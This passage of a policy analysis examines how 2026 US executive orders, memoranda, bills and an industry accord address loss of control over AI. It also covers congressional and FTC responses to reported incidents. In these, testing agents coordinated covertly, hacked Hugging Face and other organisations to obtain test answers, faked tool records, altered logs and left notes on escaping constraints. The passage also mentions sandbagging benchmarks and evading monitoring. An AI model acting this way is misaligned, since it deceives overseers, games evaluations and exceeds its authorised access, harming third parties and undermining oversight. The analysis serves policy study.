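The focus on human attackers is clearest in Section 4, which directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into a computer illegally, including people who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully. The section treats the agent as a person's tool. If an agent broke into a system that its operator had never told it to access, a prosecutor would have trouble finding someone to charge, because the main federal hacking statute generally requires a person who acted knowingly or intentionally.

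The order would not cover a model that regularly and convincingly lies to its engineers about what it has done if its hacking skills are too weak to meet the cyber threshold. It would cover an honest model that could hack into a bank. Executive Order 14110 had the opposite emphasis, at least on paper, because the deceptive model would have met its evasion clause.

Hacking skill is a partial proxy for the ability to escape control, since a system would have to get past its developer's security to leave the developer's computers. But a model can write a false report without hacking skill. It could also avoid the review by deliberately doing badly on the cyber benchmark, unless the classified process checks for this.

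The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (July 9, 2026) identifies "an apparent shift in focus from AI safety" to AI security. It gives aligning AI with human values as an example of safety, and protecting AI from external threats such as cyberattacks as an example of security. That description of the shift is broadly accurate, though the order focuses at least as much on protecting other computers from AI.

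The researchers also listed practical gaps. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria for covered models might be too narrow, and the review might be too short to find the risks. The order does not define "covered frontier model" or settle who has the resources to build the benchmark. It relies on existing money, and the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in 2027. Collecting sensitive model details in federal systems would also give attackers a new target. Apart from the narrow criteria, these gaps concern how well a cyber review would work, so closing them would not add a test for deception.

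### NSPM-11 and whose control it protects

Three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum on AI in the military and intelligence agencies that does discuss control. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires those agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed", and steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives.

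Controllability, as the memorandum defines it, is nearly the opposite of loss of control, and the definition is clearer than anything in the 2025 AI Action Plan. It would exclude a system that resisted correction or deceived its operators well enough to defeat monitoring. The memorandum also tells agencies to prioritise research on controllability and to submit standard testing methods within 120 days. The Council on Foreign Relations commentary *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* paraphrases the standard as "steerable to the commander's intent, and controllable when it drifts".

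Control here means the government's control over the AI systems it uses. The same paragraph requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend, or materially modify it without federal knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though waivers of up to a year are allowed. The Defense Department had been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February, so it was a current concern that a supplier might withhold its product.

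Under this policy, the developer could repair a model that misleads its operators only with the government's approval, and should not be able to shut it down alone. A military has good reasons not to want a contractor to be able to shut down a model during an operation. But the developer usually knows the model best and may be the first to discover that it misleads its operators. The arrangement is safe only if the agency can recognise the problem and act quickly.

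NSPM-11's definition of incident response is narrower than its idea of control. The definition covers degraded performance and the loss or leakage of data, so it might not cover an agent that completed its mission while ignoring a limit on its authority. NSPM-11 also rescinded and replaced the October 2024 National Security Memorandum, which had ordered tests of frontier models for "system autonomy". The new standards apply to systems the national security agencies use, not to every frontier model.

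### The June restriction on Fable 5

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed an order describing model review as voluntary, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from accessing Anthropic's Fable 5. The department was responding to a security vulnerability whose seriousness was disputed. The Brennan Center (2026), which describes Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Claude Mythos 5, called the ban "chaotic". Bullock explains that, in practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public entirely.

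The government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models became available again, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Federal review in this case consisted of a ban after release, followed by security fixes. Bullock thought officials had apparently been caught by surprise and had improvised with legal powers not designed for AI, without giving the company due process.

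On June 26 OpenAI introduced the next large release, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners and said it was limiting access at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch in early July, and the model came out on July 9. Google later said it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

The Fable case shows that the executive branch could get a commercial model off the market within days. It is weaker evidence about federal policy on loss of control, because the reported worry was what hackers might do with the model. An export restriction also limits only who has access, so it would not stop a system from misbehaving while its own American developers were using it.

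### An unpublished framework and the licensing dispute

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4 officials went over the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that officials did not plan to publish it and that only participating companies would learn the details.

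Executive Order 14409 requires secrecy for the benchmarking process but not for the framework. A White House official told Axios that the administration had no duty to "broadcast" something just because it was unclassified. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to withhold the framework "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, Forlini reported. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) did reveal one detail, that nothing in the framework restricts open models after their release, when developers can no longer recall them.

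The framework was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it. They could not tell which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. They also could not check whether reviewers looked for deception in the models. The order does not forbid reviewers from doing so, but the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* suggests, based on leaked details, that the framework left out many of the core concerns about AI safety.

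Critics from both the right and the left argued that the government had created a licensing system without admitting it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the June order set up "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", and that the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 had confirmed this. In August, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that no single step amounted to licensing, but that after the action against Anthropic every company would see a request as a threat. The Center also feared favouritism, such as approval for a company in which the president's family had invested. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

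Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models, and administration officials continued to call the framework voluntary. According to a commentary in Just Security, Trump could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without a basis in statute.

Both sides can be right about the text, because Section 3(c) limits only Section 3, and the government used export law against Anthropic. The critics have the stronger case about what happened in practice, because OpenAI changed its launch at the government's request two weeks after a competitor had lost its product.

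### Evading control returns in two House texts

Two proposals from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, come much closer to addressing the danger that the order omits. He wrote the first, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It is a discussion draft dated June 2, the day Trump signed his order. The second, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is a bill dated July 22.

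Both include a frontier model "evading control of such developer or a user" in their definition of catastrophic risk. This wording avoids two problems of the 2023 evasion clause because it clearly makes the model the actor and does not require deception. But the evasion counts as a catastrophic risk only if it could foreseeably kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Both definitions list cyberattacks by a model with no meaningful human oversight separately, with the same threshold.

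Both texts also list "loss of control" of a frontier model as a "critical safety incident", but neither defines the phrase. S. 2938, the 2025 Senate bill, had a definition broad enough to include a scheduling error. Under these texts, a developer would have to decide whether an agent that ignored an instruction for ten minutes was out of control. Commerce Department regulations could perhaps settle this.

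The FRONTIER Act adds deception, which the draft's definition of an incident lacks. A developer would have to report a model that used "deceptive techniques" against it to subvert its controls or monitoring, if this demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The duty excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit such deception, which is sensible because developers would otherwise have a reason not to run these evaluations. But a test of hacking skill is not designed to elicit deception, so a model that deceived its developer during one could still be reportable.

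The duties in the July bill are much firmer than anything in Executive Order 14409:

- Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have 72 hours to report an incident once they had reasonable grounds to believe it had happened. Penalties could reach $1 million a day.
- Large developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the government a summary of the risks from models they use internally.
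- The very largest, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would need a licensed outside organisation to assess their safeguards at least every six months.

The Commerce Secretary could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. A company that disobeyed could face penalties of $10 million a day, and people who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. Courts could review final orders. Because internal use is included, the Secretary could act on a dangerous model that its developer had never released, which S. 2938's bar on release would not allow.

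This would become the only lawful way for the government to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so a president could not use export controls for that purpose. A president might still cite another reason.

In exchange for these powers, the draft would, for three years, block state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but opposed it as written because of this provision. The July bill's block is narrower but has no end date. It covers new state obligations on developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reporting, including reports of loss of control.

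Congress has enacted neither text. The June draft was a request for comments, and ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers thought it unlikely to get out of committee. The bill number and committee are blank in the July text of the FRONTIER Act, though the Center for American Progress described it in August as recently introduced.

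## After July 2026: Washington responds to AI agents that broke into outside systems

On July 21, 2026, the day before the date on the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were supposed to solve a cybersecurity test but went looking for the answers instead. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Anthropic reported on July 30 that Claude models had hacked three organisations, the first in April, and later added a fourth case. In August, Nolan (2026) reported that Meta had become the third large developer to disclose such a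 breach. Google followed in September, according to The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

These cases differ from misuse because no one asked for the intrusions. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ChatGPT owner says AI acted on its own* (2026) reported that OpenAI's software breached security controls to get the answers to its test. People did make the intrusions easier. OpenAI had lowered the models' guardrails for the test, and a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside firm that ran tests for Anthropic, left an environment connected to the internet while the models were told that it was not. But screening customers would not have prevented the intrusions, because the only user was the developer or its contractor.

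Whether the Hugging Face case was loss of control in the full sense depends on whether OpenAI could readily have stopped it. The company was running the test and could presumably have ended it, but the agents were partly hidden from it, and it did not act decisively on the warnings it had. In a letter to OpenAI that drew on the published investigations, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, pointed out that the company's security systems flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5, and that testing continued each time (Casar, 2026). The agents had also faked records of the tools they used and tried to alter logs, and none of them alerted a human.

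The revoked evasion clause described this conduct fairly well, since it covered evading oversight by deception or obfuscation. Executive Order 14409 would have helped much less because its voluntary review takes place before a developer releases a model to partners, and these agents escaped during the developer's own testing. OpenAI also said one of the models involved was a prototype it never intended to release.

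### Agents on federal websites

In late September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also visited US government websites. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026) and ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) described the contact fairly mildly. DiMolfetta's *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (2026) was more specific and noted that former officials had warned in August of unintended intrusions by autonomous agents.

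The best evidence on how serious this was comes from *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI research non-profit Transluce. The researchers examined traces that agents had left on a website-scanning service and in a Portuguese web archive. They found two crude, failed hacking attempts, one on an Education Department site for civil rights data and one on Canada's national archive. Agents had also probed sites of the White House, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the departments of War, Justice and Commerce, among others, sometimes against the sites' usage policies.

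The researchers found no case in which an agent obtained information that was not already public. Agents did reach federal websites, as reported, but "accessed government data" suggests something worse than the evidence supports. The datasets would not include requests that agents sent by other routes, so they do not rule out a more serious intrusion.

### Congress asks for the logs

The first request to OpenAI was bipartisan. On August 3, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee asked how the models had got around safeguards and why nobody had noticed sooner, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026).

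A week later, 29 House Democrats led by Rep. Casar wrote to OpenAI, and 22 of them also wrote to Anthropic. The letter to OpenAI, published by Casar's office (2026), contains 23 questions, several about control in the strict sense. The members asked when OpenAI could have halted the incident and what that would have required, whether the models had disabled or evaded monitoring, and how often in the past year an agent used inside the company had changed its own permissions. They also asked about a Reuters report that one agent had left notes on how others could free themselves from OpenAI's constraints.

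The letter to Anthropic, also from Rep. Casar's office (2026), challenged the company's decision to class its incidents as operational failures rather than alignment failures. Anthropic had done so on the grounds that the models believed the internet they had reached was simulated. The members replied that the evidence for this belief seemed to be the models' own written reasoning, and that Anthropic's research had found such reasoning often omits what drives a model's behaviour. Anthropic moved closer to its critics' position in September, when *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The assessment found no attempt at concealment.

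OpenAI answered on August 31 without releasing its logs. Casar called the response insufficient, objecting that the outside investigators had received only six days of supervised access, had not seen all the models' output, and could examine only the period from June 26 to July 13, although agents had first breached OpenAI's internet boundary on May 26. He could not compel OpenAI to provide more, because a letter from members of Congress is only a request and the minority party in the House cannot issue a subpoena on its own. In a third letter, Rep. Casar's office (2026) had asked Speaker Mike Johnson for open hearings with the chief executives of the largest AI companies.

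Pressure from the Senate was more bipartisan. In a September 9 letter to Sam Altman, Blumenthal (2026) described "a more sprawling and significant campaign to evade its safeguards and monitoring" than OpenAI had first disclosed. He was also troubled by reports that the company's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to audit and more prone to deception. A day later Josh Hawley, his Republican co-sponsor on S. 2938, opened an investigation as chairman of a Senate homeland security subcommittee. Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Hawley called it "reckless" not to take more drastic action once researchers knew agents had gone rogue.

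Senator Hawley asked OpenAI 16 questions, with answers due by October 1, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. CyberScoop reported that he also asked for internal communications and complained that the outside auditors had "limited visibility" into what led to the attack. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

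### The "Rogue AI" hearing

Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing, "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", on September 30. Altman declined to appear, according to Hawley, so the senators heard about OpenAI's agents from people outside the company (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

Chris Painter, METR's president, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, and that those on the message board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents worked out ways to cheat, then spent days hiding the cheating by interfering with logs and disguising how they had completed their tasks. He said the Hugging Face break-in was "just an offshoot of this much more ambitious goal". If he is right, a policy aimed only at the hacking would miss the larger problem of the agents' sustained effort to deceive the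 testers.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, said models already scheme and their capabilities are advancing faster than the tools for monitoring them. He recommended independent evaluations throughout development, stronger monitoring, and preserving people's ability to inspect models' reasoning. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how far away AI systems were from communicating in ways that people could no longer clearly interpret. Hobbhahn replied, "Minus 12 months." Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English, and he knew of no reliable fix. This is a serious problem for any law that relies on developers reading what their models write.

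Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, looked further ahead, to companies putting "AIs in charge of making the AIs that make the AIs" and people directly supervising less and less of the work. Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos spoke mostly about misuse. In his example, from Monterrey, Mexico, an AI system pointed a human attacker towards a water utility's operational network and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility no longer used its default credentials.

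Hawley proposed a liability principle, "if you break it, you pay for it." Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, thought existing negligence, product liability and consumer protection laws might cover some cases but would produce years of confusing litigation. Criminal statutes fit badly because they usually require proof of human intent. Ohm urged lawmakers to consider strict liability for agents that cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure, so that victims would not have to prove the developer was careless.

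Hawley's version would have covered the Hugging Face incident, but Ohm's probably would not, because nobody was hurt and the target was a software platform. Either would work only if somebody discovered the damage and traced it to a developer, and Anthropic's intrusions went unnoticed for months. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that companies might never publicly report many incidents. A duty to disclose incidents therefore has to come before liability, or at least with it. The day before the hearing, the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had tested existing law by suing OpenAI in California under the state's computer-access statute, asking the court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

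The senators disagreed about China, though not along party lines. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, feared that slowing down would put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not do the same, and Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that China would not pause. Gallego doubted that a government which severely restricts the internet would let rogue agents loose in its own economy. He makes a good point about rogue agents, but it does not show that Beijing would slow the development of more capable models. The size of any disadvantage also depends on the safeguard, since a general pause could delay American developers by months or years, while ending a test after the second security warning would delay them very little.

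### Two bills: a kill switch and a ban

On July 23, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which resembles the off-switch that the 2025 AI Action Plan left out. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, explains that developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Homeland Security Secretary could order developers to use it. According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, the triggers include a loss-of-control event and unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but the draft is dated July 13, so they did not write it in response.

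A federal power to order an AI system shut down would be much stronger than anything in Executive Order 14409. However, it would have done little about the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI could already shut its system down, but it apparently did not know about the intrusion until days after it began, and the government knew even less. A shutdown power therefore needs an accompanying reporting duty, such as the 72-hour rule in the FRONTIER Act.

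The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar introduced in September, goes furthest. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would apply to systems already in use. The sponsors might accept part of that objection, since Casar treats some of today's models as dangerous in his letters. But a ban on precursors has to distinguish warning signs from ordinary useful abilities, and a list that makes widely used products illegal will be very hard to pass.

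Casar seems to have accepted the point, at least tactically. In November he said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. Sanders kept pushing for the broad version. In a Senate speech in early December he called AI a "national emergency" and again urged a pause and a ban, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026). The bill has not become law.

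### The White House accord

The White House preferred a promise. On September 29, the day before Hawley's hearing, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Some technology executives had suggested slowing development or risking a loss of control, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which reproduces much of the text. The accord does not slow anything. It commits each company to four layers of controls and audits:

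1. Internal controls monitor the models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same things.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

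The phrase about hacking comes from the summer's events. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connected it to incidents that three of the signatories had disclosed. The accord does not use the term "loss of control", but it now plainly presents the model as the actor to fear, and is clearer on that point than the 2023 evasion clause. It is also narrower. Its first layer lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as the areas to monitor, the same three that Commerce Secretary Lutnick gave CAISI in 2025. The reported text does not mention deception or resistance to shutdown. An agent that altered its own activity log without entering any forbidden system would break the accord only if "alignment" covers that behavior.

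The layers' requirements for companies are sensible and more specific than the 2023 voluntary commitments. The second layer might have made a difference at OpenAI, where testing continued after security systems raised alarms. But the reported text does not require companies to publish their auditors' findings, tell the government about incidents or withhold a model that fails an assessment. Each company also appears free to choose its own auditor.

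Nobody can enforce the accord itself. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text says only that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, credited Trump's leadership with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". Vice President Vance defended the general approach, which Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, summarised as working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

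Basu summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That afternoon, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, which gave critics of self-policing new evidence. A company that overrules its own staff can still formally satisfy the second layer. The third and fourth layers are supposed to guard against this, so the accord's value depends mostly on how independent the auditors and board committees are.

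Trump also signed an executive order that day directing agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) announced the change, and Trump asked Congress to write it into law. The new name imposes no safety duty, but it could make legislation confusing. The order applies the term to nearly everything the government used to call AI, including spam filters, while S. 2938 and the Sanders bill use "superintelligence" for especially powerful and dangerous future systems.

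### The Federal Trade Commission

While the White House relied on promises, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used compulsory powers. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. The inquiry had begun over the summer. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

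The commission's authority covers unfair or deceptive business practices. That authority is hard to apply to loss of control, because the law was written to protect consumers and the summer's victims were mostly other organisations. It applies more easily when a company has told customers that its safeguards work and they do not. The accord might therefore be slightly more enforceable than its signatories intended, since a company that publicly promises outside audits and then skips them could be accused of deceiving its customers. The commission could not easily make that accusation against a developer that had promised nothing.

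### Talks with China

Control of AI also became a subject of US diplomacy with China. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents after a summit in September. When Trump met President Xi Jinping again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control".

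Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more definite, describing an agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

Bessent's agreement concerns how much authority commanders delegate. A general who let even a perfectly obedient system choose targets alone would violate it. The agreement would still be satisfied if an officer approved every strike while relying on a system that gave false reports. The September incident channel is closer to the problem that the Hugging Face agents raised. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese network during a test, Beijing could easily take it for a deliberate attack. A quick explanation from Washington might prevent retaliation, but Washington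 could give one only if the company had noticed the intrusion and told the government.
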